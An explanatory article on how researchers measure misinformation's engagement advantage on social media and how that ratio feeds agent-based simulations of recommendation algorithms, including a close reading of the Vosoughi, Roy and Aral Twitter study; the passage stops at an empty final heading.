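# The engagement advantage of misinformation and its effect on virality in simulated social networks

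## How posts spread on social media and what the simulations assume

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person posting it means to deceive. Researchers often find that it gets more likes, comments and shares on social media than accurate news does, though the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on what they count. The engagement advantage of misinformation is engagement with misinformation divided by engagement with accurate news, on a stated measure, so a value of 1 means no advantage.

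Other researchers simulate social networks to learn which recommendation algorithms (the rules that pick and order the posts a user sees) spread misinformation furthest. Many of these simulations assume that misinformation has an engagement advantage. To judge their results, a reader needs to know how real posts spread and which parts of that process the simulations include.

### One post, from publication to reshare

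When a user with 2,000 followers posts a link to a news story, many of the followers will never see it. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Arvind Narayanan uses this figure in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) to explain why the order of a feed matters so much.

If a platform shows a post 900 times to 600 different people, the post's exposure is 900 and its reach is 600. Platforms usually report exposure as impressions or views. In an example from the guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, a person who sees the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but only one viewer. The choice between the two counts can change which content looks prominent. Facebook's published rankings used a measure close to reach. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular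 Content* (2021) instead counted impressions in the feeds of 1,315 panelists over three months, and found that many sensationalist news and opinion sites appeared more often than mainstream news.

Some of the 600 people react. Engagement means the recorded reactions to a post, such as likes, shares, comments and clicks, and platforms define it broadly. Twitter's *About your activity dashboard* counts a click anywhere on the post, including on the username or profile photo. Twitter, now X, divides total engagement by impressions to get an engagement rate. If the news story gets six likes, one comment and two reshares, its engagement is nine and its engagement rate is 9/900, or 1%. That would be decent on most platforms, since Narayanan puts the rate below 1% on most of them and a little over 5% on TikTok.

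Posts with high engagement often don't have wide reach. When Facebook began publishing lists of its most-viewed content, its product manager Stepanov (2021) pointed out in *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* that the posts most people see aren't necessarily the ones that draw the most reactions. It is also hard to tell from a reaction what the person thought. The New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) described an analysis of more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 in which users had shared about 75% of news links without clicking on them. Such a share is evidence that the headline or picture appealed to someone, but it is poor evidence that they read the article and even poorer evidence that they believed it.

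The two reshares matter more than the likes because each one can put the story in front of people who don't follow the original poster. Some of those people reshare it too, and the resulting tree of reshares is the original post's cascade. In the 2000s neither Facebook nor Twitter let users reshare a post from their feeds, so a post mostly reached only the poster's own subscribers.

A post with a big cascade is popular, but it may not be viral in the strict sense, which requires that it spread from person to person and not from one account with a huge audience. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, turned this into a number. For a cascade $T$ containing $n$ people, with $d_{ij}$ the number of steps along the tree between persons $i$ and $j$, structural virality is the average distance between all pairs:

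$$\nu(T)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}d_{ij}$$

If 100 people all reshare a post directly from the original, $\nu$ is about 1.98, and it stays just under 2 however large the broadcast grows. If each person instead reshares it from the one before, in a single chain, $\nu$ is 34. Real cascades fall between these values, mostly near the lower one. The researchers traced about 1.2 billion postings of links on Twitter and found that structural virality was typically low at every cascade size, which suggests that popularity came mainly from the largest single broadcast. They also noted that over 99% of cascades end within one generation, and that "viral hits" occur about once in a million. A simulation in which ordinary posts regularly spread through most of the network is therefore unrealistic, whatever it assumes about misinformation.

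Cascades are also sensitive to small changes in how likely users are to see a post. Narayanan simulated a post on a network where users reshare what they see with a certain probability, then lowered the chance that a user would see it. A 10% reduction hardly changed the post's reach, but a 20% reduction cut it tenfold, leaving the post in the poster's immediate neighbourhood. The specific numbers are unimportant, as Narayanan notes, but the sensitivity matters for the engagement advantage. A small advantage can likewise presumably start a cascade, so assuming a ratio of 1.5 rather than 1.1 may make a very large difference by the end of a run.

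### What a recommendation algorithm does

On a large platform, the algorithm first narrows the available posts to a few hundred candidates. It then scores each one by how likely the user is to engage with it and sorts the feed roughly by score, with adjustments for things like variety. Narayanan summarizes the scoring as a prediction based on how similar users reacted to similar posts.

A platform that ranks posts by engagement has to decide how much each type of reaction counts. In the formula that Facebook introduced in 2018, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. YouTube instead optimises for expected watch time. A type of post that people often reshare but spend little time on could therefore do very well under one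 formula and badly under another.

Simulations mostly use simpler rules, which fall into a few families:

- A chronological feed puts the newest posts first, usually from accounts the user follows.
- A random feed draws posts by chance, and serves mainly as a baseline.
- Popularity-based ranking favours posts that have already drawn much engagement, and in its plain form gives every user the same list.
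- Collaborative filtering looks for patterns in behaviour: it recommends what similar users engaged with, or posts that attract the same people as the user's earlier choices.
- Content-based filtering recommends posts whose topics match the user's interests.

Amplification is the extra exposure an algorithm gives a post relative to a stated baseline, such as a random or chronological feed. Narayanan argues that showing the newest posts first is also an algorithm, and one that still favours accounts with large followings. An algorithm can therefore amplify misinformation relative to a random feed but reduce its exposure relative to a chronological one.

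### Why researchers build artificial networks

Companies routinely test a ranking rule by changing it for some users and comparing them with the rest (A/B tests). Outsiders can rarely run such experiments, and *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) describes nearly everything about the feeds except their final output as hidden from the public. In March 2023 Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which major platform companies examined the effects of their own algorithms.

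Even a company with full access would have difficulty measuring this with an A/B test, because the test assumes that users behave independently of one another, and in a cascade they don't. If users in the test group reshare more false stories, those stories also appear in the control group's feeds, and the comparison understates the effect. Ideally, the company would compare two copies of the whole network, with everyone's feed changed in one of them.

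An agent-based model is a simplified simulation in which many artificial users, called agents, each follow individual rules, and the overall pattern emerges from their interaction. In *Can We Stop Fake News?*, Gausen, Luk and Guo (2021) built one with 10,000 agents, based on Twitter. At every time step, agents who believe a story try to convince their neighbours and succeed with a set probability. Some neighbours become deniers instead and try to win others over. The researchers calibrated the model by adjusting the probabilities until the simulated curve matched Twitter data on a real COVID-19 story. They then ran it again with countermeasures, such as warnings that make agents less likely to believe the story. Their agents have neighbours but no ranked feed. To study recommendation algorithms, a modeller has to add a feed that changes what it shows each agent in response to that agent's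 reactions.

Chance plays a large part in these simulations. Two runs with the same network and rules can produce cascades of very different sizes, so a single run means little and modellers average over several. Averaging doesn't make the rules more realistic, however. Gausen and colleagues say that such models are useful for comparing policies but don't give exact predictions, because of their assumptions and simplifications. That is fair as long as the simplifications affect all the policies about equally, but if one of them favours a particular policy, the comparison is no more reliable than the predictions.

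### What counts as misinformation in the data

Any measured engagement advantage depends on someone having sorted posts into false and accurate, and there are two common ways to do it.

A claim label applies to a statement. For example, a fact-checker investigates the claim that a vaccine causes shingles and rules it false. This comes closest to what most people mean by misinformation, but Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) point out in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* that fact-checkers can evaluate only a small fraction of what people post each day. Fact-checkers also tend to pick claims that somebody disputes, which leaves out most ordinary accurate news. Their verdicts come late, so a platform has to decide whether to recommend a post before a verdict on it exists.

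A source label applies to a website or account. NewsGuard, for example, employs journalists who score news sites on nine criteria. A low-credibility source is one that raters judge to publish false or misleading content often, and researchers count every link to that site as misinformation or as a proxy for it. This method lets them label millions of posts. Lin and colleagues compiled ratings for 11,520 web domains from six expert sources and found that the experts broadly agreed on which sites were better than others. They agreed much less on the threshold for low quality. If a researcher calls every site scoring below 0.60 low-quality, the label covers 80% of the sites in one set of ratings and 29% in another, partly because the raters chose different sites to rate.

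Source labels also can't assess posts that contain only text, a limitation that *Friends as Sensors* (2026) acknowledges in its own use of NewsGuard scores. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X, matching links against lists of low- and high-credibility sites labelled only about 2.2% of posts. Source labels also classify a true story from a reliable outlet as reliable news even when it is used misleadingly. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Washington Post headline saying that vaccinated people now made up a majority of COVID deaths. This was true because most people were vaccinated by then, but users who also shared anti-vaccine articles from unreliable sites shared it disproportionately.

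The opposite error, putting a low-credibility label on accurate posts, is probably the bigger problem for measuring an engagement advantage. In *Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19 are less likely to spread misinformation*, Broniatowski, Kerchner and colleagues (2022) had people read a sample of 3,000 posts. Of the posts linking to the more credible sites, 5.33% contained false claims. Posts linking to "not credible" sites, the worst label, were 3.67 times as likely to contain them, a rate of about 20%, so roughly four in five of these posts contained no false claim.

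Classifying posts by their source can understate or overstate how much engagement falsehood attracts. Suppose false posts draw twice the engagement of accurate ones and nothing else about a post matters. If 20% of posts in the low-credibility group and 5% in the credible group are false, the low-credibility group would average only about 1.14 times the engagement of the credible group. In practice, an outlet's partisanship, headline style and number of followers also matter, and these could produce a large gap between the groups even if falsehood itself had no effect on engagement. A ratio based on source labels therefore measures a difference between outlets, and using it to estimate the effect of falsehood requires further assumptions.

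### From a measured gap to a dangerous algorithm

A modeller who wants false posts to be more engaging has to choose the size of the advantage, which may come from a measured ratio or a general impression of the literature. The model can apply this advantage as a higher chance that an agent reshares a false post, or as a higher starting engagement for false posts. *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives fake news an initial engagement of 1.5 and real news 1.0.

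The engagement advantage assigned to misinformation affects some algorithms more than others. Popularity-based ranking sorts by engagement, so posts with a head start rise, get more exposure and then gain more engagement. Random and chronological feeds ignore engagement when they pick posts. If the simulation finds that popularity-based ranking spreads the most misinformation, part of that result comes from the value chosen for the advantage. That part could be small or nearly the whole result, and the only way to know is to run the model again with different values.

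A measured engagement advantage may also mean something different once it is used in a simulation. A ratio of likes is a doubtful guide to how often agents should reshare, as is a ratio between groups of websites to how agents should treat a false claim. Engagement totals from a live platform also already include the effects of its algorithm. Suppose a false story got 50% more shares than an accurate one only because the feed showed it to 50% more people, who were no more inclined to share it. A modeller who makes agents 1.5 times as likely to share the false story, and then adds a ranking algorithm, counts the same amplification twice.

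## Choosing how to measure the engagement advantage

To avoid that double counting, a modeller needs a ratio that excludes exposure, meaning how widely the platform showed each post, but most published ratios include it. Researchers commonly use five measures, and their results can differ a thousandfold for the same two accounts.

Consider an invented example. In one month, a low-credibility account with 10,000 followers publishes 10 posts, which get 40,000 impressions and 1,200 engagements. A credible account with 1,000,000 followers publishes 100 posts, which get 4,000,000 impressions and 100,000 engagements. Four of the measures give these results:

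| Measure | Question | Low-credibility | Credible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total engagement | Which sources collect more reactions overall? | 1,200 | 100,000 | 0.012 |
| Engagement per post | Whose typical post collects more reactions? | 120 | 1,000 | 0.12 |
| Engagement per post per 1,000 followers | Who gets more reactions for an audience of a given size? | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Engagement per impression | Whose posts are likelier to draw a reaction each time someone sees them? | 3% | 2.5% | 1.2 |

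Total engagement depends heavily on how many accounts each group has and how often they post. It suits questions about the whole news supply, such as what share of all reactions goes to unreliable sources. Engagement per post removes the effect of posting volume, but the credible account still benefits from having 100 times as many followers. Dividing by followers is meant to correct for that, and Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) uses the resulting ratio as its "misinformation premium".

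Engagement per impression is the closest of the four to a probability, but researchers have often lacked the data for it. Twitter's data interface supplied impressions only from January 2023, according to *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023). *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) follows four years of news consumption using a dataset Facebook released, which counts views and clicks for each link. The dataset includes only links with at least about 100 shares, so its per-view rates describe links that were already fairly widely shared. The paper also classes clicks with views as passive engagement, whereas Twitter counted clicks as ordinary engagement, so rates from the two platforms aren't comparable unless researchers treat clicks the same way in both.

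The fifth measure compares posts by the same user, so it can't be calculated from the two accounts in the table. If a third account's links to credible sites average 50 engagements and its links to low-credibility sites average 55, its ratio is 1.1, and its follower count can't explain the difference. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) makes this comparison on seven platforms by giving each user a separate baseline in a regression. The drawback is that users who share only one kind of source contribute nothing to the estimate, and they may include the most prolific spreaders of misinformation.

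### Splitting a ratio into exposure and response

Let an account have $F$ followers, $N$ posts, $V$ impressions and $E$ engagements. Multiplying and dividing by $V$ gives

$$\frac{E}{NF}=\frac{V}{NF}\times\frac{E}{V}$$

Engagement per post per follower equals exposure (impressions per post per follower) times response (engagement per impression). In the table, the low-credibility account gets 0.4 impressions per post per follower and the credible account gets 0.04, so the exposure ratio is 10. The response ratio is 1.2, so the ratio of engagement per post per follower is 10 × 1.2 = 12.

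The same calculation works for the other measures. Per post, the exposure ratio is 0.1, which gives 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12. For total engagement, it is 0.01, which gives 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.012. The response ratio is 1.2 for every measure, so the large differences in the table come entirely from exposure.

Science Feedback's data allow a rough version of this split for the three platforms where it had view counts. On X, low-credibility accounts got about 10 times the interactions per post per follower and 5 times the views, which implies a response ratio of about 2. On TikTok both figures were about 2, so the response ratio is about 1 and the whole advantage comes from exposure. On YouTube the figures were 8 and 5, which implies a response ratio of 1.6, but the same report elsewhere gives 11 for interactions, which would raise the ratio to 2.2. Because these figures compare averages across many posts,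 the average response rates they imply give extra weight to posts with many views per follower.

An exposure ratio of 10 may overstate how much the algorithm favours the account, because enthusiastic followers may reshare its posts more or the account may be small. In a feed that ranks by engagement, higher response also causes higher exposure, so the response ratio of 1.2 may explain some of the exposure ratio. The response ratio depends on the platform's targeting as well as on what people like, because the platform shows posts to the users it expects to react, and it may predict reactions better for one kind of post than for the other.

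### Why small accounts look strong per follower

Dividing by followers is a fair correction only if an account with 100 times the followers gets 100 times the impressions per post. If impressions per post instead grow as $F^{\beta}$ with $\beta<1$, impressions per post per follower scale as $F^{\beta-1}$ and shrink as accounts get bigger. In the invented example, 100 times the followers brings 10 times the impressions per post, so $\beta$ is 0.5. On that curve, a credible account with only 10,000 followers would get 4,000 impressions per post, the same as the low-credibility account, and the ratio per follower would fall from 12 to 1.2.

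There are good reasons to expect $\beta<1$. Old, large accounts presumably accumulate followers who have lost interest or left the platform. Posts also reach people who don't follow the account, and their reactions count in the numerator even though the people aren't counted in the denominator. This raises the ratio more for accounts with few followers.

Science Feedback's figures for credible accounts on X show how much engagement per follower can vary with account size. Accounts in the smallest of four size bands averaged 5.0 interactions per post per 1,000 followers, and those in the largest averaged 0.20. This 25-fold difference is larger than the overall gap between low-credibility and credible accounts on X. Low-credibility accounts still had a higher rate within every size band, so size doesn't explain the whole gap.

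The pattern also appears outside news. Keller Center's *Follower Count vs. Engagement* analysed 1.8 million purchases from influencer marketing campaigns and found higher engagement rates for smaller influencers. There is also some evidence that follower counts are a poor guide to a news page's prospects. *Followers do not dictate the virality of news outlets on social media* (Sangiorgio, Cinelli and colleagues, 2024) studied about 57 million Facebook posts and found that engagement grew or shrank at similar weekly rates for small and large pages, though the smaller pages grew faster over three months. These results concern growth, so they are only indirect evidence about engagement per follower.

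Low-credibility accounts are sometimes larger than the others, and correcting for follower count then lowers their engagement ratio. *Understanding Engagement with U.S. (Mis)Information News Sources on Facebook* (Edelson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) covers 7.5 million posts by 2,551 news publishers around the 2020 election. In every partisan group except the far right, the median misinformation page had considerably more followers than the median page from other publishers. The 236 misinformation pages drew 2 billion total interactions against 5.4 billion for the rest, a ratio of 0.37. They averaged 4,670 interactions per post against 765, a ratio of 6.1. The median misinformation page had 1.46 interactions per follower against 2.06 (a ratio of 0.71), but the means were 3.71 and 3.15 (1.18) because a few misinformation pages did exceptionally well. The per-follower measure sums a page's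 interactions over the whole period without dividing by its number of posts, so pages that post often score higher.

Measuring engagement per follower and per post gave different results. NYU's *Fake news gets more engagement on Facebook — but only if it's right-wing* reported the team's earlier findings per follower, where publishing misinformation was associated with more engagement only on the far right. The later paper found a higher median engagement per post for misinformation pages in every partisan group. According to an interviewer in a broadcast carried by GPB, a US public broadcaster, Facebook responded to the earlier findings with the distinction Stepanov drew between drawing reactions and being seen. Edelson and colleagues accept the point in their paper, writing that they would need impressions to tell whether misinformation is really more engaging. They tried video views as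 a substitute but found 283 videos with more engagements than views, since people can react to a video without watching it.

### The out-engage factor

*Dynamics and triggers of misinformation on vaccines* (Brugnoli, Delmastro and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure from Italy, where questionable sources had up to 11 times the engagement of reliable ones. The study covers 353,530 posts about vaccines that 682 news sources published on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube from 2016 to 2021. It classed 161 of the sources as questionable, based on ratings from fact-checking organisations.

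For each day, Brugnoli and colleagues computed interactions per post per follower for the questionable sources ($E_Q$) and the reliable ones ($E_R$). Their out-engage factor is the larger value divided by the smaller, with a sign for which group led:

$$P=\begin{cases}E_Q/E_R & \text{if } E_Q>E_R\\ 0 & \text{if } E_Q=E_R\\ -E_R/E_Q & \text{if } E_Q<E_R\end{cases}$$

If questionable sources get 6 and reliable ones 2, $P$ is 3, and if the values are the other way round it is −3.

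They then took the median separately for the days on which each group led. Before the pandemic, it was 26.2 on days when questionable sources led and 2.3, ignoring the sign, on days when reliable sources led. The figure of 11 is 26.2 divided by 2.3, so it compares only the sizes of the two groups' leads, not how often each group led. If questionable sources had led on only 10 days in 100, with the same margins, the figure would still be 11, although reliable sources would have been ahead on a typical day. A modeller who wants an engagement advantage needs the typical value of $E_Q/E_R$ over all days rather than this ratio of medians.

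The raw counts do not show a large engagement advantage for questionable sources. Questionable sources drew 10.9 million interactions and reliable ones 84.3 million, a ratio of 0.13. Per post, they drew about 245 and 273, a ratio of 0.90. Even before the pandemic, when the reported advantage was greatest, the ratio per post was only about 1.09. The very large advantage appears only when interactions are divided by followers and winning days are treated separately.

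Brugnoli and colleagues say that dividing by follower count has "a huge impact" on the comparison between the two groups, because it reduces the weight of sources with many followers and increases the weight of sources with few. They consider it necessary because mainstream outlets would otherwise show more interactions just because they have bigger audiences. When they compare vaccine posts with other posts from the same group of sources, the follower count cancels out.

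Some correction for followers is justified, but dividing fully by follower count overcorrects if $\beta$ is below 1. The effect of the correction also differs by platform. The median questionable source had fewer followers than the median reliable one on Facebook (31,550 against 50,088) and Twitter (1,461 against 6,883), but about four times as many on YouTube. The daily figures pool all four platforms.

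### Which measure for which parameter

Most simulations need the probability that an agent shares a post it sees. The matching measure is shares per impression, which excludes likes and comments because the mix of reactions can differ between misinformation and credible posts. For example, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* found that replies made up a smaller part of the response to low-credibility posts than to credible posts with the same total engagement.

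If every engagement in the invented example were a share, agents should share 2.5% of the credible posts they see and 3% of the low-credibility ones. Multiplying 2.5% by the per-follower ratio of 12 would make them share 30% of low-credibility posts, ten times the rate in the data.

When impression data are unavailable, the engagement ratio within the same user is probably the best substitute. It removes differences in followers, but the platform may still have shown some of a user's posts more widely than others. The ratio can therefore overstate the difference in sharing, or understate it if the platform demotes low-credibility links.

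Some models, like that of Jakobsen and colleagues, instead give each post a starting level of engagement. The closest real-world measure is engagement per post soon after publication, before ranking has had much effect. Published counts are usually taken too late for this. Edelson and colleagues, for example, mostly counted interactions two weeks after posting.

Follower counts and posting rates can go into the simulation directly, as the number of connections each account has and the number of posts it makes. The remaining ratios are then more useful for checking the output than as inputs. If the feed distributes exposure realistically, a simulation of the two invented accounts with their follower counts, posting rates and a response ratio of 1.2 should produce ratios near 0.012 in total, 0.12 per post and 12 per follower. If the ratios are far from these values, the modeller should look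 for an error in the network or the feed before raising the response ratio.

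## Evidence from fact-checked claims

Much of the belief that misinformation has an engagement advantage comes from one study of Twitter. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) compared claims that fact-checkers had ruled true or false, and reported that users were 70% more likely to retweet the false ones. Because the study labelled individual claims, its ratio should be closer to the effect of falsehood than one based on comparing websites. The ratio measures something slightly different from the sharing ratio that a simulation needs, though the two look similar.

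### Tracing 126,000 cascades

The researchers searched Twitter's archive for replies that linked to fact-checks from six sites, including Snopes and PolitiFact. For each reply, they took the tweet it answered and collected that tweet's retweets. They then looked for other tweets with the same picture, link or text. After removing accounts that looked automated, they had about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017.

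These cascades came from only 2,448 distinct claims, of which 1,699 were false, 490 true and 259 mixed. The researchers call all of these claims rumours, whether or not they are true. One rumour can start many cascades, because different people post the same claim independently. Cascades of the same rumour aren't independent evidence, so the study's findings about true claims depend on 490 rumours. The researchers allowed for this dependence in their margins of error.

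They described each cascade with four numbers. Its size is the number of users who tweeted or retweeted the claim. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of retweets, and its maximum breadth is the largest number of users at any one step. Its structural virality is the average distance between pairs of users. One cascade in their supplement has an original poster, two users at the first step, four at the second and one at the third. It has size 8, depth 3, maximum breadth 4 and structural virality 2.54.

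False cascades scored higher on all four measures in every topic, especially politics. The top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 users, whereas true cascades rarely passed 1,000. True cascades took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 users, but the largest true cascade had only 1,649 users, so this speed comparison is probably based on very few true cascades.

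The counts in the supplement allow several other comparisons, and the engagement advantage depends heavily on which one a modeller picks:

| Measure | False | True | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascades with at least one retweet | 38.6% | 25.2% | 1.53 |
| Average cascade size | 42.7 users | 8.3 users | 5.1 |
| Largest cascade | 46,895 users | 1,649 users | 28 |

Most cascades, true or false, were a tweet that nobody retweeted. The ratio of average sizes is much larger than 1.53 because a few huge false cascades dominate the average. A modest advantage at each step can produce such a gap, since every extra share can lead to more shares.

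### What the 70% figure measures

The 70% figure comes from a logistic regression, which models the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether a retweet happened. The model adjusts for the poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status. Its coefficient for falsehood is 0.535, so the odds of a retweet are $e^{0.535}\approx1.71$ times as high for false claims as for true or mixed ones.

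An odds ratio above 1 is larger than the corresponding ratio of probabilities, and the two are close only when the probabilities are small. In the table, 38.6% of false cascades and 25.2% of true ones had a retweet, so the ratio of probabilities is 1.53, while the odds ratio is (0.386/0.614)/(0.252/0.748), or 1.86. Multiplying an agent's sharing probability by 1.7 is therefore reasonable if agents rarely share, but too much if they share often.

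There is also some doubt about what the model counts. Vosoughi and colleagues describe its 3,724,197 observations as impressions, or occasions when a user could have retweeted. But users tweeted these rumours more than 4.5 million times, and there can't have been fewer impressions than retweets. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, studied the same cascades and report exactly 3,724,197 retweets.

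Each observation is therefore probably a share, which may or may not have led to another. If so, the 1.71 describes how readily one share leads to the next, which depends on both how many people saw the share and how willing they were to pass it on. Adjusting for followers removes some of the difference in exposure, but the result still isn't the ratio of shares per impression that most simulations need.

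### Bots

Vosoughi and colleagues used an algorithm to identify likely bots and excluded 13.2% of accounts from their main analysis. When they included the bots, true and false cascades grew by similar proportions. They concluded that falsehood spreads further than truth because of people rather than bots.

The researchers also tried a stricter rule that classed 27% of accounts as bots. False cascades were still larger, which they took as confirmation. But under this rule 26.0% of false cascades and 20.6% of true ones had a retweet, a ratio of 1.27, so about half of the advantage on this measure disappeared. Partly automated accounts may have been helping to spread the false rumours, or the rule may have removed many ordinary people who happened to share them. Either way, the finding that false rumours spread more is more secure than the estimate of how much more.

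### Comparing cascades of the same size

Large cascades tend to be deeper and broader than small ones regardless of content, so false cascades might have an unusual shape only because they are larger. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander tested this on the same Twitter data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). They compared sets of true and false cascades matched by number of users.

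The differences in depth, breadth and structural virality nearly vanished. The method can detect differences in shape, as Juul and Ugander showed by applying it to cascades of petitions, videos, pictures and news, where the differences between types remained.

A simple model shows why matching on size has this effect. Let the reproduction number $R$ be the average number of further shares that one share causes, and suppose that the number varies at random from share to share, following a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts). Take a particular cascade $T$ with $n$ users, in which user $i$ causes $k_i$ further shares. Its probability is

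$$P(T)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{-R}R^{k_i}}{k_i!}=e^{-nR}R^{\,n-1}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k_i!}$$

The $R$ terms combine because the $k_i$ must add up to $n-1$, the number of users other than the original poster. The combined term depends only on the size $n$, so it is the same for every cascade of that size. Raising $R$ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes a cascade of 100 users much more likely, but it doesn't change what such a cascade typically looks like.

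Juul makes the same point in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* about a standard epidemic model, in which infected people later recover. Infectiousness changes how likely infections are, but not the order of events that determines who infects whom. In Juul's simulations, cascades with different reproduction numbers matched after adjustment for size, but only if the same model had produced them. The Twitter result therefore suggests that true and false claims spread in the same way, but that false claims have a higher $R$.

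This simplifies modelling, because a modeller can give false posts a higher chance of being shared and leave every other rule unchanged. It also affects which countermeasures look promising. Ugander argues in Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) that restraining accounts with huge followings, or flagging stories that have passed through long chains of people, would slow true and false news equally.

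No true cascade had more than 1,649 users, so there was nothing to compare the larger false cascades with, and those are the ones people worry about most.

The shapes of the cascades are also partly inferred. Twitter's data link every retweet to the original tweet, even if the user found it through somebody else's retweet, so Vosoughi and colleagues inferred the real path from the timing of retweets and from who followed whom. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) compares this standard method with other reconstructions, using a statistic that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones. For structural virality, the standard method differed from two of the alternatives by 0.20 and 0.22, while true and false cascades in the original study differed by only 0.107. Errors in the paths may affect true and false cascades alike, but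 small differences in shape are still weak evidence. Differences in size are more reliable, because counting retweets doesn't require knowing their path.

Pröllochs and Feuerriegel found that shares further from the original tweet led to fewer new shares, and that this decline was weaker for false rumours. A higher $R$ alone wouldn't produce this difference. They interpret it as herd behaviour, with users going along with those who shared before them. If the effect were large, false cascades should be deeper than true ones of the same size, but Juul and Ugander didn't find this. The difference could also appear without herding if false rumours vary more in infectiousness than true ones, because only the most infectious rumours reach great depth.

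### Which true claims get checked

Fact-checkers mostly pick disputed claims, so the true claims in the study are ones that somebody found suspicious enough to investigate. These claims may spread quite differently from ordinary true news.

Suppose users share 3.4% of the false claims they see, 2% of the doubtful claims that turn out to be true, and 4% of ordinary true stories. The engagement advantage of false claims would be 1.7 relative to doubtful true claims and 0.85 relative to ordinary true stories. A study of fact-checked claims would report the 1.7, and a simulation that applied it to all real news would wrongly make false claims more likely to be shared than ordinary true stories.

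The popularity of a claim may also influence whether anyone checks it. If fact-checkers notice false claims mainly after they go viral, but check true ones for other reasons, the sample will contain too many viral false claims. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (Chuai and Zhao, 2020) has this problem. Its data come from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, where an official committee had labelled the 22,479 fake items after they had spread widely, while the 10,000 true items came from credible verified accounts.

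Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated this objection and built a second sample. They ran rumour-detection software on about 3 million English-language tweets from 2016 until it had found 300 candidates. They discarded those that weren't really rumours or that one of the six sites had already checked, leaving 169. Three students independently investigated the claims and agreed on 90% of the cascades. The false rumours again spread further. At least one retweet occurred in 26.8% of false cascades and 16.1% of true ones, a ratio of 1.67.

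This addresses the concern about fact-checkers' choices well, but only partly addresses the concern about ordinary news. The software looked for rumours, so the true claims it found were still rumours, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample may miss stories that never spread. The study supports the conclusion that false rumours on Twitter outperformed true ones, but it gives little evidence about how false rumours compare with routine reporting.

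Vosoughi and colleagues mention in a note that an earlier study by Friggeri and colleagues, which followed about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, found that true rumours, not false ones, got more shares per rumour, with little difference in depth. They consider this inconclusive because the sample was smaller and predated the rise of false news after 2013. The date is a fair objection, but the sample size is a less convincing one, since their own data cover 2,448 rumours. They add, correctly, that more shares don't necessarily mean deeper or faster spread, but shares per rumour may be what a modeller wants to reproduce.

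### Novelty, emotion and outrage

Vosoughi and colleagues suggested that people share false claims because the claims are more novel. To test this, they took about 5,000 users who had retweeted a rumour and sampled about 25,000 tweets from the accounts these users followed in the 60 days before the retweet. They measured how much the rumour differed from these earlier tweets with a topic model, which describes each tweet as a mixture of 200 topics. False rumours differed more than true ones on all three distance measures.

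The replies seemed to fit this explanation. Replies to false rumours contained more words associated with surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones contained more associated with sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. But the novelty test included only people who had retweeted, not those who saw a rumour and ignored it, so the researchers say they can't claim that novelty made anyone more likely to share.

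Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) related emotional language to the size of the same cascades in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion*. They scored the words in the replies, although they mostly discuss the results as if the language came from the rumours. Among false rumours, more positive language went with larger cascades. An increase of one standard deviation corresponded to 61% more users and a 38% longer lifetime. Among true rumours, negative language went with wider spread. Anger, anticipation and trust were associated with a larger lead for false rumours, and surprise, fear and disgust with a smaller one.

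An emotion can help explain why false claims spread further only if it is more common with false claims and is associated with more sharing of them. No emotion in these data clearly meets both conditions. Surprise, fear and disgust were more common with false rumours but weren't associated with their wider spread. Anger, anticipation and trust were associated with wider spread of false rumours but were more common with true ones. The paper reports associations, so the emotions in replies may differ because larger cascades attract different repliers.

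Chuai and Zhao analysed the text of Weibo posts and found that fake items contained more anger and less joy than true ones. In their regression for fake news, raising anger's share of a post's emotional content by 0.1 and lowering joy's by 0.1 was associated with 5.8 more retweets. When anger instead replaced other negative emotions, the increase was 2.2. Chuai and Zhao call the effect causal, but their evidence is a regression with control variables, and the fake items in their data had already spread widely before anyone labelled them.

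Their survey of Weibo users suggests how anger might lead people to share. Participants who read widely shared fake items reported stronger motives to share information and to relieve anxiety. The conflict with the Twitter results may come from the difference between posts and replies, or between the two platforms. This conflict is a good reason not to build a particular emotion into a simulation based on either study alone.

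Moral outrage, a response to a perceived moral wrong, is a narrower candidate than anger. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin and colleagues (2024) found that links from low-quality sources provoked more outrage on Facebook and Twitter than links from trustworthy ones. Links of both kinds that provoked more outrage were also shared more. These findings meet both conditions, but the labels apply to sources, so differences between outlets could again affect the comparison.

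### Does falsity itself do the work?

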